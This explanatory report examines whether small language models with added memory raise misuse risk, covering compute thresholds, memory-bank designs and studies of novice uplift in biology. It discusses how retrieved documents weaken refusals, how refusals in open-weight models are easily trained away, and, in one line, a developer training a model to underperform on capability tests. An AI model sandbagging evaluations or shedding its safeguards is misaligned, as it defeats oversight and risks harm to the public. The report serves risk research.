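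Attackers can also get the computing power they need. Puri estimated what it would take to repeat real campaigns with small models. One was a 2015 fraud against the technology company Ubiquiti, in which criminals posed as employees and asked colleagues to transfer money. The company lost more than $46 million. Puri's version used 2,500 to 25,000 emails of 100 to 500 tokens each over two to four weeks, or at most 12.5 million tokens. A computer producing 50 tokens a second, a speed assumed here for illustration, would generate that many in about three days.

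Puri also modelled a campaign of some 65,000 posts about the Brexit referendum, the production of fake nude images, and fraud using cloned voices. A single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple processor would be powerful enough for much of the estimated range in each case. A cluster of ten such chips, which Puri says would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates.

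These calculations show that an attacker could afford to run the models, but not that the campaigns would succeed. Puri acknowledges that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size are good enough. In the risk formula, the simulation concerns n, the number of attempts, but not p, the chance of success. Records of real attacks don't settle the question, because they seldom identify the model the attackers used.

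There is also a good case that easily generated text adds little to this kind of crime. The criminals who defrauded Ubiquiti managed without a modern language model. In Puri's simulation, the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, and getting that access is probably harder than writing the messages. Solaiman and colleagues point out that platforms detect abuse partly from signals such as timing and the number of accounts behind one internet address, which better writing doesn't hide. A small model could therefore write phishing messages well and still cause little additional harm.

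Weapons work is different because errors compound across steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps and a mistake in any one of them ruins it. A model that gives correct advice on each step 90% of the time gets through all ten in about 35% of attempts, while one that is correct 70% of the time does so in about 3%. The first model is about twelve times as likely to get through the whole project, but it would be less than a third more likely to succeed at a single-step task such as writing one phishing email.

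The example understates how useful the weaker model is, since a knowledgeable user could spot and correct some mistakes. But that user needs the model less. A novice would gain most from good advice but is least able to tell when the model is wrong. Building a weapon also takes materials and a laboratory, which no language model provides. Small size is therefore a better reason to expect a low risk of weapons misuse than a low risk of fraud, particularly if the model has no added memory and tests confirm that it lacks the knowledge.

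Attacks on computers fall in between. A small model may be able to explain a known weakness or write a simple script, but finding a way into well-protected software takes much more skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on its computer-security index, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The result shows that skilled attacks no longer require a closed model, though not that a model with 10 billion parameters could carry them out. A developer who releases a small model has to judge how long its size will keep it from being used this way.

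### Training compute in law

Lawmakers face a similar problem, and two important laws use training compute where OpenAI used parameter counts. Developers can calculate compute before anyone tests the finished model, and it roughly tracks general ability. A high enough threshold also spares universities and small companies the cost of complying with rules meant for the most powerful models.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore treats it as a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training. Their developers must publish information about each new model, and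 those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Small models fall far below both the European and Californian compute thresholds. As a rule of thumb, the compute needed to train a model, in FLOP, is about six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters would therefore need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold, and ten times as many to reach the Californian one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the European threshold.

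Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests, and the number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. SB 53, as signed, has no similar way to cover a model based on its capabilities, but it requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions.

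A fixed threshold becomes less meaningful as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3 × 10²³ two years later. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example above used more than that. The results on factual recall suggest that better training would not let a smaller model hold the same knowledge, so the calculation is more convincing for reasoning than for specialist facts.

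Memory banks make compute an even weaker guide. Pouransari and colleagues built one that multiplied a model's stored parameters without doubling its training compute, a change that a compute threshold would barely reflect. The EU AI Act's criterion on parameters could reflect it, but the Act doesn't specify whether it means active or total parameters.

Falling below either threshold frees a developer from certain duties, but it isn't an official finding that the model is harmless and can't be presented as one in a risk statement. The thresholds exist mainly to catch the gravest dangers from the most capable models, not ordinary fraud, which is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses.

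If the thresholds were low enough to cover small models, they would also cover many harmless ones. Puri finds a similar problem with limits on the hardware people use to run models, since one research project on protein structures can use more computing power than any of the simulated campaigns. Puri suggests testing models directly for harmful abilities, but acknowledges that this takes considerable expertise, that tests soon go out of date, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

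## How is memory added to a small model, and how much more does it recall?

Small models have improved faster at reasoning than at recalling facts, and a memory bank is one way to close that gap. Other memory methods help a model find information in a long text without adding to the facts it knows. Papers describe both as better recall, so a reader has to check which ability improved. A memory bank is meant to overcome a limit on how much knowledge fits into a model's parameters, and researchers have measured that limit in two ways.

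### How much does a parameter hold?

Memory is measured here in bits. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers, and identifying one university out of 300 equally likely ones takes just over eight. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a city of work. They then trained models from scratch on short biographies containing these details. Because they had drawn the details at random, they could calculate how many bits the biographies contained, which was about 47 per person, not counting the name.

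After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size and shape, so the facts about one invented person take up about two dozen parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They count only knowledge that a model can use flexibly, such as by answering a question about someone's birthday, not the ability to repeat a biography.

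Real models of that size store far less knowledge than Wikipedia contains, and the same experiments suggest that this is because many facts appear too rarely in training and are mixed with worthless text. The models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. When worthless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, the models' capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a label such as "wikipedia.org" in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

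Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, because they measured something else. They trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and calculated how much further the strings could be compressed with the model's help than without it. The saving is the amount the model has memorised. It levelled off at that figure, however many strings they added. With real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to rely more on general patterns.

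The higher figure is a ceiling on everything a model retains about particular training texts, including strings nobody would ask about, while the lower one covers facts in a form the model can use. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats them as a range of 2 to 4 bits. For judging what a small model knows, the gap between the two figures matters less than the quality of the training data, which changed the result by a factor of 20. The same paper cites a much more cautious estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024), who calculated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata in 100 passes.

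### Why small models lose the rare facts

A limit on storage doesn't determine which facts a model will lack. The recall formula in *Predictable Confabulations* does, at least roughly. The researchers asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored whether the references were real and relevant. As a stand-in for how well the training data cover a topic, they counted the scholarly works on it. With the constants they fitted, and size in billions of parameters, the formula gives these scores out of 1:

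| Topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) | 0.04 | 0.15 |

By the same constants, making a model ten times larger compensates for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer works. These predictions are rough, but the references that models got right show the same pattern. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The researchers could confirm only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B gave. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

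The paper's explanation is that facts share the same parameters and interfere with one another. A fact that occurs often in training is stored strongly enough to be recalled despite the interference, and a larger model has more parameters, so its facts interfere less. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers studied finished models and couldn't vary how often each fact appeared in training. One of the five researchers co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four independently tested its accuracy against human judgement.

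A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored a fact or because it fails to retrieve one it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these two causes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had not stored 85% of the facts in the test, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Frontier models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third. The main problem for a small model is therefore missing storage, which a memory bank supplies.

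### How Apple's memory bank works

In ordinary training, every document changes every parameter, so a thousand later pages on football or recipes can overwrite what the model learned from a page about the element fermium. Common facts survive because they appear repeatedly in the training data. Pouransari and colleagues give each subject its own parameters, which only documents on that subject change.

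The researchers first sorted the training data, which consisted of 3.2 billion web documents. An embedding model turned each document into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for documents on similar subjects. A clustering algorithm then divided the documents into 16 groups, and repeatedly divided each group into 16 smaller ones. This produced four levels, with 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 groups. Each group can have its own block of parameters in the memory bank.

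When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into numbers as well. The system finds the nearest of the 16 top groups, then the nearest of the 16 groups inside that one, and so on down. This takes 64 comparisons, whereas checking every group on the lowest level would take 65,536. The result is a set of blocks,

R(x; W) = [W₁,ᵢ₁ , W₂,ᵢ₂ , W₃,ᵢ₃ , W₄,ᵢ₄]

where x is the question, W is the whole memory bank, and i₁ to i₄ are the groups chosen at the four levels. If a block at level l has s_l parameters, then

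parameters fetched = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

parameters in the bank = 16s₁ + 16²s₂ + 16³s₃ + 16⁴s₄

For the 160-million-parameter anchor model, the blocks have about 13.8 million parameters at the top level, 3.4 million at the second and 0.86 million at the third, with none at the fourth. These sizes give the 18 million fetched and 4.6 billion stored parameters mentioned earlier, so the system fetches one in every 256 stored parameters.

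The fetched blocks widen the feed-forward network in each layer of the language model. Earlier research suggests that these networks hold most of a model's factual knowledge. In this anchor model, each layer's network has 2,048 internal units, and the blocks add 336 more. Pouransari and colleagues also tried attaching memory in other ways, but widening the feed-forward networks worked best.

The anchor model was trained alone on 1.1 trillion tokens, then together with the memory bank on another 1.1 trillion. In the second stage, a third-level block is updated only about once every 4,096 training sequences, and always on related text. Later pages on football therefore rarely overwrite what a block has learned about fermium.

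In an example from the paper, the 1.4-billion-parameter model correctly completes "The atomic number of Fermium is" with 100 when the system fetches the right blocks, and goes on to name the man who led the discovery. When only the top-level block is right, the model still answers 100 but adds little of substance. When every block is wrong, it answers 92, the atomic number of uranium.

### How much the memory bank adds

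The 1.4-billion-parameter model's jump from 17% to 83% on the rarest elements comes from a small test. The rarest fifth of the periodic table has about 24 elements, so the model went from roughly 4 correct answers to 20. The version with memory had also trained on twice as many tokens and used about 10% more parameters for each question, either of which might have helped.

To separate these causes, Pouransari and colleagues trained a generic memory block, which has the same size as the fetched blocks but stays the same whatever the question. They compared average accuracy on seven tests that need specific knowledge, such as trivia and school science:

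| Anchor model | No memory | Generic memory | Fetched memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Most of the gain comes from fetching the right block. Longer training alone did little. A 410-million-parameter model without memory scored 41.1% after training on 2.2 trillion tokens, only 0.2 points more than after half as many. On six other tests, mainly of reading comprehension or common sense, the largest model did about as well with generic memory (64.4%) as with fetched memory (64.5%). The controls cover only these averages, not the atomic numbers, so it's unclear how much of the jump from 17% to 83% is due to fetching.

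On average, the 160-million-parameter model with its memory bank scores about as high as a plain model with 410 million parameters. That is a substantial gain, but the system stores almost 4.8 billion parameters and scores well below a plain model with 1.4 billion. The gain is largest on questions that depend on a single rare fact stored in the bank, and most test questions don't depend on one.

### Memory compared with looking things up

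A developer could instead store the documents themselves and let the model read the relevant one. For a fair comparison, Pouransari and colleagues used the same embedding model to find a document and placed it in the input of a model without memory. They tried this with the web documents from training and with English Wikipedia. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the results on the seven knowledge tests, this time without worked examples in the input, were:

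| Set-up | Accuracy | Extra storage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory or documents | 46.9% | None | 1× |
| One web document | 46.1% | 70 terabytes | 2.3× |
| One Wikipedia article | 49.2% | 21 gigabytes | 1.7× |
| Memory bank | 52.4% | 42 gigabytes | 1.1× |

The memory bank did best. It also added the least computation, because the model didn't have to read a longer input. However, the retrieval system was deliberately basic. It supplied one document, chosen by similarity alone, to models with no training in following instructions. A good search tool attached to a model that can use it would probably do much better, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise. The two methods can also be combined, and a 410-million-parameter model scored 44.5% with the memory bank, 41.6% with retrieval from Wikipedia and 45.7% with both.

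### Adding memory to someone else's model

Pouransari and colleagues also attached memory banks to three open-weight models that other companies had already trained. They left the models' own parameters unchanged and trained only the banks, on 1.1 trillion tokens each. This table shows accuracy before and after:

| Model | Atomic numbers | Seven knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 1.7% → 49.2% | 34.3% → 38.2% |
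| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 53.4% → 90.4% | 40.6% → 44.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 96.6% → 96.6% | 46.6% → 50.5% |

Llama 3.2 1B could already give the atomic numbers of 114 of the 118 elements without added memory, and adding memory didn't raise that number. Its score on the broader tests still rose by 3.9 points, the same gain as the other two models. Memory can add a great deal, but only where the model lacks the facts, so the gain on one subject is a poor guide to the gain on another.

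The Llama result is also a reason not to infer recall from size. Llama 3.2 1B is smaller than Apple's 1.4-billion-parameter anchor model, yet it recalled almost every element without help, while Apple's model got only 17% of the rarest ones right. The two developers trained their models on different data. To find out whether a small model can recall a certain kind of fact, someone would have to test it on facts of that kind.

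Adding memory slightly lowered scores on the tests of reading and common sense, from 53.9% to 52.1% for Qwen and from 58.9% to 57.6% for Llama. According to the paper, this is probably because the companies had used better-chosen training data than the web documents in the banks.

### DeepSeek's lookup table

Apple's system chooses memory once per question, based on the subject, while Engram, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, chooses it at every token, based on the wording. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that ordinary models use a lot of computation to recognise familiar phrases. In one example, a model needs about six layers to go from interpreting "Wales" as a country to recognising "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular woman. A model could save that computation by looking the phrase up.

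At each position in the text, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens in a very large table, ignoring differences such as capital letters. It finds the row with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number. Each row contains numbers that the model learned in training. Because there are far more possible phrases than rows, different phrases can share a row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each phrase length and combines the resulting rows.

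The table gives the same result for a phrase wherever it occurs, although its meaning may differ. A gate deals with this by comparing the looked-up content with the model's current representation of the text:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the current representation and k is a representation computed from the looked-up rows. Both are rescaled to a standard size, and d is the number of entries in each. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the looked-up content by α before using it, so content that doesn't fit the context has little effect.

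The main Engram model isn't small by the definition used here. It has about 27 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to sub-networks called experts, and it uses only a few experts for each token. Cheng and colleagues compared it with another mixture-of-experts model that had the same number of total and active parameters and the same training data. The only major difference was that 5.7 billion of the Engram model's parameters went into the lookup table instead of into more experts.

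| Test | More experts | Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Reasoning improved more than plain factual recall, which is surprising for a memory mechanism. Cheng and colleagues think that looking phrases up frees the early layers for other work. As evidence, they found that Engram's fifth layer behaves most like about the twelfth layer of the other model. Engram was also better at finding several items hidden in a long text, with 97.0% accuracy compared with the other model's 84.2%.

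The evidence for smaller models is thinner. In one experiment, researchers attached tables of up to 13 billion parameters to a model with 3 billion parameters, 568 million of them active. The model predicted text better as the table grew, but the researchers didn't test it on factual questions in this experiment. Memory also can't replace the rest of the model. Models of up to 10 billion parameters did best when the table got 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token, and giving it nearly all of them made the model worse.

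### Markers in a long text

Shah and colleagues' meta-tokens address a weakness in attention, the process that sets how much each earlier token affects the current one. In a long text, attention can spread over so many tokens that the important one has little effect. Meta-tokens do not add to the facts a model has stored.

Shah and colleagues inserted blank markers at random points in the training text, amounting to about a tenth of its length. They also added a second attention step in which markers attend only to other markers. The model doesn't have to predict the markers, so it is free to use them for something else, and it appears to store a compressed version of the preceding text in each one. It can then find a relevant passage by going from a later marker to an earlier one.

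The main test of recall asks for a particular item from one of several lists. The researchers stretched the model's context window, the length of text it can normally handle, from about 1,000 tokens to about 4,000 or 8,000. Then they trained it further on lists of various lengths and tested it inside and beyond the window:

| Window and longest training example | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
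|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 | 90.2% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 and 4,000 | 91.2% | 93.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 and 8,000 | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.0% | 26.1% | 9.6% |

The model's recall is excellent within its context window, even when the input is twice as long as the longest training example. Recall soon drops sharply beyond the window. At twice the window's length, the model got fewer than one answer in ten right, although the abstract describes it as generalising to that length.

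The test was also easier than finding a clause in a contract, because the researchers put a marker next to the list that contained the answer, and a person with a real document wouldn't know where to put one. On a task that required working with the text rather than just finding an item, counting how often a word appeared in a marked section, the best model scored between 16% and 33% inside its window.

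### A store for what no longer fits

*M+* adds memory to Llama 3.1 8B so that it can handle much longer texts. Without the added memory, the model is small under the definition used here. With the memory, it reads a text in pieces of 512 tokens and, in every layer, compresses each piece into 256 memory vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the piece. A short-term memory holds 10,240 vectors per layer. When new vectors displace old ones, the old ones move to a long-term store, which has room for about 150,000 per layer.

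To answer a question, a retriever trained together with the model picks 2,560 vectors from the long-term store. The system sorts them by age and adds them to the short-term memory. The store can sit in a computer's ordinary memory, so it needs little extra space on the graphics card.

The researchers tested retention by giving the model a short passage, then increasing amounts of unrelated text, then a question about the passage. M+ still recalled some answers after 160,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, while its predecessor, MemoryLLM, failed beyond 20,000. Part of that gain came from a newer base model and more training. A version with both improvements but no long-term store could recall answers up to about 50,000 tokens, so the store roughly tripled the range.

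At that distance, the retriever found only about 30% of the relevant vectors, though a random choice would find 3%. Compression also loses detail, so M+ is the worse choice when a document fits into the model's window. On six sets of questions about shorter documents, M+ averaged 32.8, while an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a 16,000-token window averaged 35.8.

A user who gives M+ a chemistry textbook can ask about the first chapter after the model has read the last. Without the textbook, the model has only what it learned in training. The 160,000 tokens therefore measure how much text a user can supply, whereas Apple's memory bank comes with knowledge already in it.

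### How large is a model with a memory bank?

Apple's largest system shows how hard it is to describe such a model with one number. Its anchor model has 1.44 billion parameters. For each question, the system fetches another 153 million from a bank of 21.1 billion. At 2 bits per parameter, the capacity for facts would be:

| Parameters counted | Number | Capacity for facts |
|---|---|---|
| Always loaded | 1.44 billion | 2.9 billion bits |
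| In use for one question | 1.59 billion | 3.2 billion bits |
| Stored in total | 22.6 billion | 45 billion bits |

Only the first two rows describe a small model. At two bytes per parameter, the system needs about 3 gigabytes of fast memory to answer a question, which a laptop can provide, and 45 gigabytes of storage. Each answer uses only a small fraction of the memory bank, but a person who asks about many subjects can eventually use all of it.

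The capacity of 45 billion bits is about three times what Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks. It is an upper limit, because reaching 2 bits per parameter takes about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and few rare facts appear that often on the web.

Training compute gives yet another answer. By the usual rule of thumb, with only the parameters in use counted, the two training stages of about 1.1 trillion tokens each took:

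anchor alone: 6 × 1.44 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

anchor and memory: 6 × 1.59 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 1.05 × 10²² FLOP

Training takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP in total, the same as for a plain model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same number of training tokens. A plain model with all 22.6 billion parameters would have taken 15 times as much. The memory bank therefore adds almost nothing to the compute total, which is about 500 times below the European Union's threshold.

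A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count is often a better guide to its factual recall than the number of parameters it uses at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ordinary models stored only about 1.3 times as many facts as mixture-of-experts models that had the same total but used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. *Predictable Confabulations* found that mixture-of-experts models fit its trend when measured by total parameters. In the Engram experiments, a plain model with 4.1 billion parameters scored 33.0% on TriviaQA, while a mixture-of-experts model without a lookup table scored 48.8% with the same number of active parameters but 26.7 billion in total.

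Apple's design probably gains less from its total parameters than a mixture-of-experts model does, because it chooses a few blocks at the start of an answer and keeps them, rather than choosing again at every token. On the seven knowledge tests, Apple's system with almost 4.8 billion stored parameters performed like a plain model with about 400 million. The total count would therefore overstate what the system can do on most questions, although for a question about a rare element, the active count would be an understatement.

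## Does added recall raise misuse risk?

A memory bank can supply facts that a small model would otherwise lack, such as the atomic numbers of rare elements. This may raise misuse risk, because some harmful tasks fail when the person attempting them doesn't have the necessary facts, and supplying those facts would make the tasks more likely to succeed. This argument assumes that the model will share the facts with someone who means harm, and that this person couldn't get them as easily elsewhere.

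As a simplification, one can write the chance p that an attempt succeeds as a product,

p = f × r × h × m

where f is the chance that the person can get the facts, r the chance that the person and the model together reason correctly from them, h the chance that the person has the hands-on skill, and m the chance of obtaining the materials or access. Added memory mainly changes f. If f₀ is its value with everything already available, including search engines, and f₁ its value after the new model's release, the added chance of success is

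(f₁ − f₀) × r × h × m

These invented figures show how much the result depends on the task:

| Invented task | f₀ | f₁ | r × h × m | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Finding a stranger's home address | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 18% | 54% |
| Building a biological weapon | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Better recall barely affects phishing, which requires few facts. It triples the chance of finding the address, because that task requires little besides recall. It also doubles the chance of building the weapon, but that chance stays tiny because most attempts fail for other reasons. The doubling could still matter, since a single success would do great damage.

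### Which tasks fail for lack of facts?

Supplying missing facts and measuring the improvement can show whether their absence was the obstacle. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. On questions that required looking up entries in the official list of dangerous goods, web search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9%, close to the scores of large models without search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points, so the benefit varies greatly between models even on a lookup task.

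Search helps less when the questions are harder to reason about. On *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of expert knowledge, five frontier models gained between 1.5 and 5.2 points from unlimited web search. Small models might gain more, since they store fewer facts, but the comparison didn't include any.

Studies of novices come closer to measuring help with harmful tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on difficult biology problems that could be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to frontier models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also did better than experts working without them on three of the four tests that had expert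 results.

The novices without models could search the web for any fact, so access to facts was not enough. The models presumably also helped people recognise which facts mattered and reason from them. A memory bank would provide only part of that help.

Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use frontier models as well as the internet, and switched off the models' safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

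People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models), and they tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues later combined the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Based on this trial, a very large benefit is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that people needed to see how to do things as well as read about them.

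The models also made factual errors. One task required people to choose DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Better recall might have prevented some of these mistakes, though the task also required the models to analyse DNA sequences.

Both studies used frontier models from mid-2025. Today's frontier models are much stronger, but a small model with a memory bank may well be weaker than the ones these novices used. Both studies cover only biology. Cyberattacks have no laboratory stage, so the results from computer-based tasks may be a better guide to cyberattack risk than the laboratory results, but a comparable trial with novice hackers would be better than either.

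### Does a memory bank add dangerous knowledge?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a small model a general-purpose memory bank and measures its dangerous knowledge before and after. The size of the effect therefore has to be inferred.

Pouransari and colleagues conclude that small models with memory banks match ordinary models with twice as many parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama models on biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and accuracy was 56% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 66% for one with 3 billion. That is about six points for each doubling in size, so a memory bank might add roughly six points to the smaller model's score. The gain could be much larger for rare facts that the bank contains, and close to zero if the web pages used to train the bank contain little of the relevant biology.

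The closest direct measurement comes from work on a much larger model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to make dangerous knowledge removable from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. They added eight experts to the 256 in each layer and trained the model so that texts on biological hazards changed only the new experts and the routing that selects them. They then removed the new experts and trained the rest of the model to suppress the dangerous knowledge that remained.

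Without the new experts, the model scored 32.4% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. With them restored, it scored 80.8%, almost as high as the original model's 83.2%. After a correction for guessing, the share of questions it answered correctly rose from about 10% to 74%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam, rose by only three points. In computer security, the new experts raised the WMDP score from 28.2% to 46.5%.

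These results show that a small set of added parameters, about 3% of the model's experts, can hold most of its measured knowledge of a dangerous subject. They can't be used to predict what a general memory bank would do, because Jin and colleagues built the experts to hold hazardous knowledge and had deliberately weakened the rest of the model. A bank trained on ordinary web pages would spread its parameters over thousands of subjects, most of them harmless.

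Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested models closer to the size that matters here, with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They attached a separate module for each of four specialist fields, including virology and cybersecurity. In an 800-million-parameter model, each module had 49 million parameters. With a module switched on, the model predicted text in that field about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data. Leaving the module off had a greater effect in larger models, probably because more of what they learn about a field is specific to it. The researchers measured how well the models predicted scientific papers and other specialist texts, but did not test whether they could answer a dangerous question.

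The missing experiment could start with Llama 3.2 1B, since Pouransari and colleagues have already attached a memory bank to it. Researchers would first remove any tendency to refuse, then test the model on WMDP under four conditions: without memory, with the generic block Apple used as a control, with fetched memory, and with web search. Comparing the last two would show whether the bank adds anything to what a user could already get.

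WMDP would be a reasonable starting point for testing whether added recall raises misuse risk. Its creators left out 122 biosecurity questions because they contained sensitive information. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that two models scored about as well on those questions as on the public ones. The researchers would also need open-ended questions and experts to grade the answers. They should report results for rare and common facts separately, because if the memory bank had its greatest effect on rare facts, an average over common ones could hide it.

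The number of questions also affects how small a gain a test can detect. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 60%, chance would typically change the difference between two independent tests by about two points, so a six-point gain would be fairly easy to detect but a one-point gain would not.

### Will the model share what it can recall?

Studies of retrieval test this more directly, because researchers supply the facts and then ask for something harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models. The questions covered subjects from fraud to explosives, and all the answers were in Wikipedia. The researchers asked each question without documents, with a set that included the answer, with related documents that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. Three of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and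 this table shows how often they gave the correct answer:

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All three models gave far more correct answers when they had the necessary document. But a model can fail without documents because it lacks the facts or because it refuses to answer, so missing facts don't account for the whole increase.

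The results for harmless questions help to separate the two causes. When the documents included the answer, Llama got 87.8% of harmless questions right but only 41.3% of harmful ones, so its refusal training probably still blocked many answers. Qwen scored about 82% on both, which suggests that its refusal training had almost no effect when the documents included the answer. Supplying the facts may therefore be enough to get harmful answers from a model like Qwen, but a malicious user would also have to overcome the refusals of a model like Llama. If the model is open-weight, that takes only a short round of further training.

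Retrieved documents can also weaken refusals without supplying the dangerous fact. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. Six of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions ask directly for harmful help, so the study concerns misuse, but it measured only whether another model judged the answers unsafe, not whether they would have helped a criminal.

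With five retrieved paragraphs, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the questions, up from 0.3% without them. About four-fifths of these unsafe answers came when the retrieved text was safe. Sometimes the model turned harmless information into harmful advice, for example by using a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS to explain how to evade pursuit. In other cases, it added information from its training despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising documents differs so much from the situations in safety training that the model fails to refuse when it should.

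The effect varied among small models. Zephyr 7B, which lacks safety training, was about equally unsafe with and without safe documents. Gemma 7B became slightly safer with them, but it was poor at using documents and refused 22% of harmless questions.

The later study only partly supports the finding about safe documents. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied related documents without the answer, most models gave unsafe responses about as often as without documents, or less often, with Qwen the main exception. They used far fewer questions but controlled exactly which documents each model received, so the effect probably depends on the model. Still, both studies show that a model's refusals without documents are a poor guide to how it will respond with documents.

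A memory bank adds no text to the model's input, so it may not weaken refusals in this way. But it does change the calculations inside the model, and the missing experiment would also need to test whether that affects refusals.

### Harm that no user intended

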